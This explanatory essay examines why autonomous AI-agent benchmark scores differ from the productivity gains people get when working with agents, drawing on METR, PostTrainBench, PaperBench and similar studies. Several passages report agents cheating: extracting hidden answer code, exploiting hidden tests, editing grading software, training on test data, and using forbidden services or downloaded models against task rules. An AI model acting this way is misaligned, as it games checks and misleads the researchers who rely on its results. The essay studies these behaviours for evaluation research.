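# What makes AI useful to a human collaborator, and why autonomous evaluations miss it

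## What autonomous scores and assisted productivity measure

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can read files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. Developers usually test an agent by giving it a complete task, leaving it to work alone and grading the result. People who use agents at work tend to give instructions, watch, make corrections and decide what to keep. A high grade on the test doesn't necessarily mean that a person works faster with the agent's help. This matters most in machine learning research, because faster research there also brings better agents sooner, but most of the measurements so far come from software engineering.

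Reproducing a published result shows the difference well. A 2025 machine learning paper presents SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text, and reports 79.42% accuracy in classifying satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as one of 100 targets for agents working alone. An agent gets the paper's source text, links to any released code, data and trained model weights, the target figure, and a fixed number of hours on graphics processors. Nobody tells it which settings produced the figure or answers its questions. It installs the software, works out the experiment, runs it and files a report. A separate language model then checks the logs and outputs, treating the report as unproven claims, and gives a mark from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction.

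Suppose a researcher needs the same 79.42% for a comparison in her own paper and has access to the same agent. She tells it which experiment to run and what it may not change, then waits while it installs packages. She reads the first log, notices that the agent trained on more than the 16 labelled images per class that the paper allows, points this out, and waits again. The next result is slightly below the published figure, and she decides whether it is close enough to use. *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline* (2026) turns this way of working into a routine in which the researcher and the agent agree on a plan, the agent works through the subtasks on its own, and the researcher steps in at set checkpoints. Something similar seems to be normal at the leading laboratories. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly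 delegate running experiments and judge for themselves which results to trust.

This researcher wants to know whether she got her number sooner than she would have without the agent, so a score out of ten would be of little use to her.

### The pass rate

Salunkhe and colleagues ran an autonomous evaluation, a test in which an agent gets a full task description, works with no human input, and receives a score for its final output. The main result is usually a pass rate, p, the share of tasks that the agent completes by the test's own criterion. The best agent's p was 41% on papers with released code, data and weights, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had no code to start from.

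Those rates come from four agents, none of them running a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with one attempt per paper. They also depend on the tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 38 of the 39 tasks (97.4%) in CORE-Bench v1.1, where the agent has to get a paper's released code running and read off a result. Both tests involve reproducing papers, and much of the gap between 15% and 97% presumably comes from how much of the work the papers' authors had already done, though the models differ too.

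The software around the model, called the agent's harness, matters about as much. It supplies the agent's tools, memory, time limits and standing instructions. Many writers call it a "scaffold", and usage is loose enough that Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). An *evaluation* harness is separate software that assigns the tasks and grades them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and a harness together. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 51.3% on CORE-Bench v1.1 in a harness called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, even though CORE-Agent allowed it five hours a task and Codex CLI only 45 minutes.

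Research benchmarks come in several kinds. In a reproduction benchmark, the agent has to reach a published result. In an engineering competition, such as the Kaggle contests that make up MLE-bench, it may use any method, and graders compare its entry with a leaderboard of past human entries. In open-ended optimization, it is scored on how much it improves a quantity, such as the speed of a training program, before time runs out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that benchmarks are most concentrated on engineering tasks with an objective grader.

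Every kind of autonomous evaluation requires someone to specify the task and decide how to grade it beforehand, which can take a lot of work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents rebuild 20 papers from scratch. Writing the marking scheme for each paper, with help from one of its original authors, took several weeks. The agents also received the authors' clarifications on points that the paper left vague. Grading a single attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours. A researcher working on her own problem has to do the equivalent work herself, and p does not measure that work.

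### Uplift

In the narrow sense relevant to productivity, uplift is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A value of 2 means the task takes half as long with AI, and a value below 1 means it takes longer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts two other definitions. The one from the research organisation RAND is broad and includes any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute's concerns the help that AI might give to people trying to do harm.

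The time with AI has several parts:

assisted time = specifying and steering + idle waiting + checking + fixing or redoing

uplift = time without AI / assisted time

Specifying and steering covers writing the instructions, answering the agent's questions and redirecting it when it goes wrong. This work can be brief. In a study by Nadgir and colleagues, people using an agent to reproduce published results pasted in a standard prompt with a link to the code and a single target, such as the forecasting error of 0.577 that the paper on the Informer forecasting model reports for one dataset. Somebody still had to think of the rules in that prompt. One forbade changes to the scientific logic of the code, and another required the agent to stop and report after two or three failed attempts at the same error.

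Idle waiting is time when a person can do nothing useful until the agent finishes. A two-hour training run wastes almost none of a researcher's time if she writes while it runs, but two hours if she sits and watches. Nadgir and colleagues timed whole sessions, including all the waiting, so their figures may understate the gain for someone who can do other work in the meantime.

Checking means finding out whether the output is right. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) treats the agent's final message as insufficient evidence of this and relies on files and validation checks in the agent's workspace. At worst, a thorough check takes tens of hours, as it did for PaperBench's graders. People can skip the check, but then wrong numbers can end up in their papers.

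Fixing or redoing runs from changing one line to throwing the attempt away and doing the task by hand.

The ratio is a fair comparison only if the results are equally good, and it omits what a person learns by doing the work. Nadgir and colleagues list this omission as a limitation of their study, since someone who reproduces a paper by hand gets to know the code and the data.

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial. Experimenters randomly assign who works with AI on which task, so that easy tasks and quick workers aren't concentrated in one condition. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small trial in which five people made 50 attempts at 20 papers, half of them with GPT-5.4. The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long. All five participants co-authored the study, and they would have known whether they had an agent helping them.

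### Turning a pass rate into a speed-up

A pass rate is a share of tasks, while a speed-up is a ratio of times. We need a rule for converting one into the other before we can say whether a 41% pass rate overestimates or underestimates a 1.5-fold speed-up. People who call autonomous scores biased assume such a rule, usually without stating it.

The simplest rule is to assume that an agent with pass rate p saves that share of the time. If a batch of work takes T hours unaided, the person still has (1 − p)T hours to do, so the uplift is T/((1 − p)T) = 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.4, the naive prediction is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

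This calculation assumes that instructing, waiting and checking take no time, and that the person knows at once which attempts failed. It also assumes that the tasks the agent passes are as long, on average, as the ones it fails, which is doubtful if agents do better on short tasks. If instructing, waiting and checking together take a share c of the unaided time, the uplift becomes 1/((1 − p) + c). The table uses an invented value, c = 0.2.

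| Pass rate p | Naive prediction | Uplift when c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.80 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 20.00 | 4.00 |

The user breaks even when c equals p. If managing an agent takes a fifth of the time she would need to do the tasks herself, an agent that passes a fifth of them saves her no time, and one that passes fewer slows her down. Even a perfect agent cannot give an uplift above 1/c, which is 5 in this example, whereas the naive prediction grows without limit as p approaches 1.

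So far the naive prediction looks too optimistic, but it also rests on the pessimistic assumption that the person discards every failed attempt and starts again from nothing. If p = 0.4 and c = 0.2 as before, but a failed attempt saves half the work of doing the task by hand, the person spends 0.3T on repairs and 0.2T on everything else. The uplift is then 2, more than the naive prediction of 1.67. Whether the naive prediction is too high or too low therefore depends on quantities that autonomous evaluations do not usually record.

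In the one case above with both kinds of measurement, the naive prediction is far too high. A pass rate of 38 out of 39 gives a predicted 39-fold gain, but Nadgir and colleagues measured a 2.11-fold gain. The comparison is rough because the people in the trial worked on different papers, which nobody had screened to make sure the code ran. Five of the 25 manual sessions also hit the three-hour limit, which hides part of the gain but could hardly account for an eighteenfold difference.

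That is an example of level bias, an error in predicting the size of uplift. A prediction can also have ranking bias, an error about which model gives more uplift. For example, people may work faster with one model even though another passes more tasks. Trend bias is an error about how fast uplift grows. In the table, raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 triples the naive prediction but only doubles the uplift once overheads are included.

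These three biases don't always occur together. A benchmark with a severe level bias may still rank models correctly, which is all someone choosing a model needs. Ranking bias depends least on the choice of rule, because any rule under which more passes mean more speed will produce the same order. Forecasts of how quickly AI will accelerate AI research depend on the level and the trend, so the choice of rule matters a great deal for them.

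### The claim that interaction is now the limit

*Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field is trying to improve the wrong thing. Early coding agents were of little use because they could not write working code. Current agents mostly can, and Wang and colleagues argue that the obstacle is now whether people can "understand, trust, and work with" them. They propose formulas for four properties that research should measure and improve: task alignment (whether the agent understands what the person wants), steerability (how well it changes course when a person intervenes), verifiability (how well a person can tell whether its output is right) and adaptability (whether it improves with experience of the same user and project).

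Some of their evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs in which a patch passes if it satisfies a set of tests. They had two language models compare passing patches with the project developers' own fixes. Both models flagged a difference in behaviour in 57% of the patches, and the share was higher for newer agents. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, as Wang and colleagues note, because bug reports leave a good deal open, but someone has to review each one to decide.

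Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) come to a similar view in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, after analysing 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had written for its coding agent. Besides correct code, the engineers wanted an agent that asks when it is unsure, submits a plan for approval before acting and leaves unrelated code alone. The files show what engineers thought worth writing down, but they don't show what would save them the most time.

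Wang and colleagues argue that even if agents write all the code, human effort will shift to specifying what the code should do and judging whether it does it. Many of those decisions are matters of taste or company policy, or depend on something only one person knows. This is their reply to the strongest objection to studying how people work with agents, which is that the research won't matter for long. If agents keep improving at their present rate, the objection goes, they will take over coding altogether. Wang and colleagues cite the March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code.

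The assisted-time equation supports part of this. As p approaches 1, the time spent fixing and redoing work approaches zero, and the time people still spend instructing, waiting and checking sets the limit. But the reply does not show that this remaining time stays large. An agent that seldom errs needs less checking, and one that knows the project needs less instruction. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions that Nadgir and colleagues observed, the agent did everything itself after a person started it. Machines may also take over checking. The language model that graded the RECLAIM runs agreed fairly well with human graders on which runs had reproduced their target, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

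Wang and colleagues think human involvement is necessary in its own right, for accountability and for judgment in new situations, but they admit they do not know whether full autonomy is the eventual outcome. The dispute about productivity is over whether c falls as quickly as the failure rate.

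## What working alone demands: self-direction, error recovery and knowing when to stop

An agent that works alone has to make decisions that a colleague or supervisor would otherwise make. A person using the agent as an assistant can easily make some of those decisions instead, so a test that fails agents for making them badly may understate how useful they are. The agent still has to make the others itself, even when someone is working with it.

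Self-direction means choosing subgoals and filling gaps in the instructions. For example, an agent reproducing SharpZO's 79.42% has to work out which settings produced that figure. Error recovery means noticing one's own mistakes from tool output, such as a crash message or an implausible log, and undoing them. Knowing when to stop means judging when the work is finished, when it is hopeless, or when the next step is out of scope. An agent that judges this poorly may quit halfway or carry on into work that nobody requested.

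These abilities don't necessarily improve together. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs by two models that are now old: 31 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 failed by repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Because o1 passed more of the tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so it may not have given up more readily on comparable work.

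### How unattended tests reward these abilities

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a job that laboratories do for every model they release. The agent receives a small language model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, a benchmark such as a set of competition mathematics problems, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours. It has to train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. The goal and rules are exact, but the agent gets no starter code, training data or settings, so it has to choose the whole method itself. The prompt rules out any interaction with a user and includes the instruction "NEVER ask the user for feedback."

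In the original results, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Opus 4.8. The versions that the models' developers trained for general use, with far more computing power, average 51.1%.

The benchmark scores an agent only on the final model it trains. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on about 203,000 examples, and after nearly six hours the job hit a time limit with 38% of the work done. The agent checked its remaining time, cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a first version. When the evaluation script then crashed over a missing file, the agent found and downloaded the file. The trained model scored 37.3% on a programming test, up from zero. The lost time did not reduce that score, so an agent that had chosen the right amount of data at the start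 would get the same credit for the same model.

PaperBench, the test in which agents rebuild papers from scratch, is less strict about the final state. Starace and colleagues split each paper into hundreds of pass-or-fail requirements and score the agent by a weighted average of them, so correct code can earn credit even if the experiment never ran. The agent cannot see this marking scheme, so it has to judge which parts of the paper matter. When its time is up, a fresh machine runs the agent's script, and results count only if the script reproduces them there.

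Under rules like these, an agent has little reason to hold back. Nobody answers questions during a run, so asking one can't raise the score, while even a poor guess might. There is no penalty for using all the time allowed, so another attempt is worth making if it has any chance of helping. An agent that correctly judges a task hopeless gets no credit for explaining why. In PostTrainBench, if an automated judge flags a run for cheating, the run receives the untrained model's score. An agent whose training has failed would get about that score anyway, so it risks very little by cheating.

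Many agents stopped before their time ran out. In PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher within each harness. Starace and colleagues found that most of the models they tested also stopped early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem they couldn't solve, even though their instructions were to "keep working until the time limit expires".

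Starace and colleagues then removed the agent's ability to end its run and rewrote the prompts to encourage small steps. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The scores are out of date, but the reversal still matters for ranking bias because which model scored higher depended on whether the models could decide when to stop. If a person had been working with the model, she would have made that decision.

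### Turning success rates into a time horizon

Because a pass rate depends so much on the tasks, Kwa and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation METR, proposed a common unit called the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing without help.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, from choosing the right file out of four (three seconds) to making a trading simulation run 30 times faster with custom code for graphics processors (eight hours). Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean time of their successful attempts became the task's length, t. Each agent then made about eight attempts per task. Where a task had a graded score, they set a pass mark at human level. For example, the pass mark for seven research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, each eight hours long, was the average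 score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

The last step fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the agent's horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the equation becomes p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. An agent has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the factor is five, an agent with a five-hour horizon would pass 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks.

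The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If that range held generally, a five-hour horizon would mean 17 minutes to an hour of work for a researcher in code she knows well.

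Growth in the horizon is also hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

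None of METR's tasks involves back-and-forth with a person. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the method's main authors warned that doubling an AI's time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if the AI needs half as many interventions, it may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more work. He wrote that estimating a research speed-up from time horizons would require measuring how people divide their time when working with an AI of a given horizon, which would take something like screen recordings.

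### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

A horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

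| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few disputed runs can shift the curve a lot. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It inferred from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

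If a researcher asks for a working method and gets a program that looks up the stored answer, she can't use it, and she may spend an hour finding that out. METR's standard rule is therefore the closest of the three to her interests. It could still underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if plainly told not to cheat. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

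### The same abilities with a person present

Self-direction is the easiest of these for the researcher to supply, at least for the large decisions. She already knows which experiment she wants and which settings she cares about, and she can tell the agent in a sentence or two. If autonomous agents often fail because they chose the wrong experiment, their pass rate will understate how useful they are to her. The agent still has to make the small decisions itself, because if it needed instructions for every file it opened, steering it would take her more time than it saved.

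A human collaborator can also easily correct a premature stop by telling the agent to carry on. Of the 32 failed o1 runs that Kwa and colleagues sorted, 16 ended in early abandonment and 6 came from poor planning or a poor choice of tool, so a short message might have rescued as many as 22, though the true number is probably lower. When Starace and colleagues let o1 run for 36 hours on PaperBench without the option of quitting, it scored only 26.0%, barely more than with the ordinary 12-hour limit. More time evidently wasn't enough, although better direction might have helped.

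Error recovery matters about as much as it did before. The agent sees each error message first and can often fix the cause in seconds. If it can't, the person has to read the log, understand code she didn't write and explain the fault, which gives her more checking and steering to do. She has an advantage over the agent in catching planning mistakes. In the Opus 4.5 run, the progress display implied that the work would take nearly 15 hours, but the session was only ten hours long. Someone who looked at the display early could have saved most of the time the agent lost.

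Some habits that are harmless or even helpful in an unattended test do damage once a person depends on the result. An obvious example is guessing when a question would have settled the matter. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which a model starts to write code on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and adds the missing requirement, and the next version contains a new misunderstanding. Each round adds more steering, waiting and redoing, and the model could have prevented some of these rounds by asking the user one question at the start.

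Continuing past the request can be worse, because the user may not notice. In PostTrainBench, a GPT-5.1 Codex Max agent had access to a paid OpenAI service solely for grading. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it must not use the service to generate training data, but at around seven hours, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Another agent, running Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted a finished model it had downloaded, which the rules forbade. It recorded this in a comment in its script, but a researcher who looked only at the score would have believed that her training method worked.

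### Whether training for unattended success causes overreach

Developers train models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, as the January METR post points out. This training could teach the same habits that raise scores on unattended tests. If so, a laboratory that optimizes for autonomous scores might make its models worse assistants without noticing.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploitable paths, but the evidence for this is thin. Opus 4.6, their highest scorer, was also the agent that their judge flagged most often for training on test data, 12 times in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with a score of 21.6%, was never flagged. The judge is itself a language model and may make mistakes.

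Other explanations fit the same incidents. Rank and colleagues think the restriction on the OpenAI service had probably dropped out of the agent's working memory by the seventh hour, which would make the violation a failure of memory. Prompts also matter. In earlier versions of the benchmark, which used simpler prompts, an agent edited the grading software to raise its score. Agents have also shown some restraint. One Claude agent noticed that a finished version of its model would do well on the target, reread the user's constraint and went back to the untrained version.

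All of these are observations of agents that had already been trained, and none isolates training as the cause. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks but reward only one for asking a needed question or for stopping at the limits of the request. Researchers could then give both copies to people with ordinary work to do and count how often each copy did more than it was asked.

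## When a failed draft saves time and a passing one does not

Under pass-or-fail scoring, an attempt that misses one requirement gets the same mark as an empty file, while an attempt that passes every test counts as finished. A person working with an agent may repair the failed attempt in ten minutes but need an hour to tidy up the one that passed. The naive prediction of 1/(1 − p) leaves out both possibilities, which bias it in opposite directions.

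Partial usefulness is the time a person saves by starting from an AI output that does not meet the full standard. If a task takes two hours by hand and a failed draft leaves one hour of work, the draft's partial usefulness is one hour, before subtracting the time spent instructing the agent, waiting and checking. Partial usefulness is negative when, for example, someone spends three hours trying to rescue a bad draft of a task that takes two hours by hand.

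### Four outcomes at the same pass rate

Suppose a person has a batch of tasks that each take her 120 minutes by hand, and an agent passes 40% of them. For each task, she spends 5 minutes writing instructions, 5 minutes waiting and 15 minutes checking the output, for a total of 25 minutes before any repairs. The naive prediction is an uplift of 1.67, or 72 minutes per task. The real figure depends on how much work the drafts still need.

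| Work left after checking | Average minutes per task | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Failed drafts need 60 minutes of repair, passing drafts need none | 25 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 | 1.97 |
| She redoes failures from scratch, passing drafts need nothing | 25 + 0.6 × 120 = 97 | 1.24 |
| She redoes failures, and passing drafts need 30 minutes of cleaning up | 25 + 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 30 = 109 | 1.10 |
| As in the row above, but checking takes 40 minutes instead of 15 | 50 + 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 30 = 134 | 0.90 |

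An autonomous evaluation would report 40% in every row. In the top row, the naive prediction is too low, and in the bottom row, she would have finished sooner without the agent.

The break-even points are moderate. If passing drafts need no work, the naive prediction is exactly right when a failed draft leaves her 78 minutes of work, a saving of 42 minutes. If failed drafts save her more than that, the prediction is too low. If she has to redo failed drafts and clean up passing ones, the agent saves her time only when checking takes less than 26 minutes.

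The same arithmetic gives the value of a better pass rate. If failed drafts leave f minutes of work and passing drafts leave g, raising the pass rate by ten percentage points saves an average of 0.1 × (f − g) minutes per task. That is 12 minutes if failed drafts are worthless and leave all 120 minutes of work while passing drafts leave none, but only 3 minutes if failed drafts leave 60 minutes and passing drafts leave 30. A benchmark could therefore have a trend bias even if all its tests were accurate.

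### Partial credit and acceptance by an expert

Benchmarks can give an attempt credit for the requirements it meets instead of scoring it pass or fail. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of changes to AI infrastructure software, reports both the average share of test cases that the agent's code passes and the share of tasks it resolves. A task counts as resolved if the agent's code passes at least as many cases as the original developers' solution. If a task has ten test cases and the developers' solution passes them all, an attempt that passes nine counts as 0.9 on the first measure and zero on the second.

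Neither number measures the time left to finish. The missing case might come from a typo, or it might show that the whole design can't support the feature. Estimating the remaining time is even harder from scores on large open-ended projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes tasks of up to 20 hours, such as training a weather forecasting model, which graders mark from 0 to 100%. A project marked 50% could need another afternoon of work or another month.

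Another alternative is to ask whether an expert would accept the work. In open-source software, the experts are a project's maintainers, who review each proposed change (a pull request) and decide whether to merge it into the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tries to reproduce this decision. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the marking schemes, each spending more than 40 hours per task. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet to be merged, and an attempt that fails any of them scores zero.

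In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a codebase. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and then printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the code, so the attempt scores zero, although a person who noticed the problem could probably fix it in minutes. Grading work by whether an expert would accept it can therefore understate partial usefulness as badly as a test can.

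Merge decisions in live projects are a less reliable measure of quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests from agents and found that some duplicated existing work, some proposed features the maintainers didn't want, and some were closed without meaningful human attention. Only 17% were classified as failing automated builds or tests. A merge doesn't prove that the code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow software and found that the tests merged with the fixes mostly pass on the unfixed code too. Tests that pass on both versions can't show that a fix made anything faster.

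### How programmers rated code that failed its tests

*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence of partial usefulness. It studied 49 professional programmers as they judged short pieces of code by five early models. The programmers saw the task, a correct solution and one model's attempt, then rated how useful the attempt would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix.

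Of 213 attempts that failed their tests, 90 (42%) were still rated at least "somewhat useful". One of these, a function for counting even and odd numbers, only needed to take an absolute value. Only 2 of the 77 passing attempts fell below that rating. Usefulness correlated at 0.94 with expected repair effort and at 0.87 with perceived accuracy.

Dibia and colleagues deliberately picked many problems on which the tests disagreed with a measure of similarity to the correct solution, including ones where failing code looked nearly right. The 42% therefore doesn't estimate how often failed code is useful in practice. The programmers could also see the correct answer, which makes a fault much easier to find, and nobody timed any repairs. Each programmer rated usefulness and effort one after the other, so some of the 0.94 correlation may only reflect people keeping their two answers consistent.

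In this study, the pass-or-fail result predicted the programmers' effort ratings better (correlation 0.62) than the number of characters that differed from a correct solution (0.48), which could serve as an automatic estimate of repair time. A score combining the two tracked perceived value better than either alone.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

In August 2025, METR compared test results with a full manual review. It used 18 issues (requests for fixes or features) from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, both part of its randomized trial of developer productivity. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness attempted the issues alone, without seeing the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions.

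The agent's pass rate on those tests was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. METR staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues, and none was fit to merge as is. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other quality problems, such as hard-to-maintain code. One also had a fault in its core function that the human-written tests missed. The 11 failed attempts all had core faults, and they had the other defects about as often as the four that passed.

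METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those averages imply about 48 minutes for a failed attempt. Compared with 78 minutes for doing the work by hand, a failed draft would save about 30 minutes and a passing one about 52. The difference between those savings, f − g, is therefore about 22 minutes, whereas pass-or-fail scoring implies 78.

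A draft that failed its tests could even take less time to fix than one whose core code worked. For Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, the agent was asked to add support for a newer way of naming types. Its short solution ignored settings that users had registered themselves, so it failed two tests, and METR estimated that fixing everything would take 20 minutes. For stdlib-js, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The core code worked, but it lacked proper tests and documentation and had formatting errors, which METR estimated would take 30 minutes to fix.

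These figures don't establish the direction of the level bias. For the 15 reviewed attempts, p was 27%, so the naive prediction is a speedup of 1.36, or about 57 minutes per issue. Repairs alone would take 42 minutes. If instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its work took less than 15 minutes in total, the naive prediction would understate the speedup. If they took more than 36 minutes, the agent would slow the person down. METR did not measure this time, and it describes its repair times as very rough because its reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers and had a finished human solution to compare with. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, so drafts may need less work elsewhere.

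### What maintainers would accept

For a larger study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers of the widely used Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written pull requests. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the requests, which covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had screened for fairness. METR sent the maintainers only the attempts that had passed the automated tests and counted the rest as rejected.

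Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their predecessors. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. This allows a comparison between models and past human contributors, but only if the reviewers' inconsistency affects both in the same way. If reviewers also accept some poor patches by mistake, the adjusted rates are too high.

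After this correction, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The uncorrected gap was 35 points. Reviewers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some objected to style or verbosity, but others found that a patch broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. METR had also told reviewers to ignore missing tests, the most common defect in its August study, so the gap could have been wider without that instruction.

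A rejected patch can still save time. METR asked the maintainers to rate each patch's progress towards being mergeable, then counted every patch rated above 80% as a success. Even by that measure, the models scored only about half as high as they did under automated grading, so minor objections to nearly finished patches don't fully explain the gap. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would need to write the patch themselves, two of the quantities needed to estimate uplift. METR's published results use the merge decisions and progress ratings, not these times.

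METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and submit a better version. A maintainer who asked an agent to follow the project's style might have had a mergeable patch a few minutes later, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. METR claims that, without more human feedback or better prompting, reading a benchmark score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve would overstate the agent's usefulness. It does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work.

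The study also contains a hint that automated tests bias the ranking of models. METR turned both sets of results into 50% time horizons. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes by the automated tests, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 35 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 31. The order reversed when METR used the maintainers' decisions, with GPT-5 at 2 minutes, Claude Opus 4 at 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 6. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. But SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, which makes these horizons unstable, and a difference of two minutes is weak evidence.

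Merge rates also rose more slowly than automated scores, by 9.6 points a year, which might mean that the benchmark exaggerates progress. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release. There is much stronger evidence that automated scores exceed merge rates than that the gap is growing.

### Tests that reject correct work

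Automated grading can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that flaws in the tests or the problem description made 59.4% of the problems extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person.

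The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the request, so many working solutions crashed before they could be tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had requested. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

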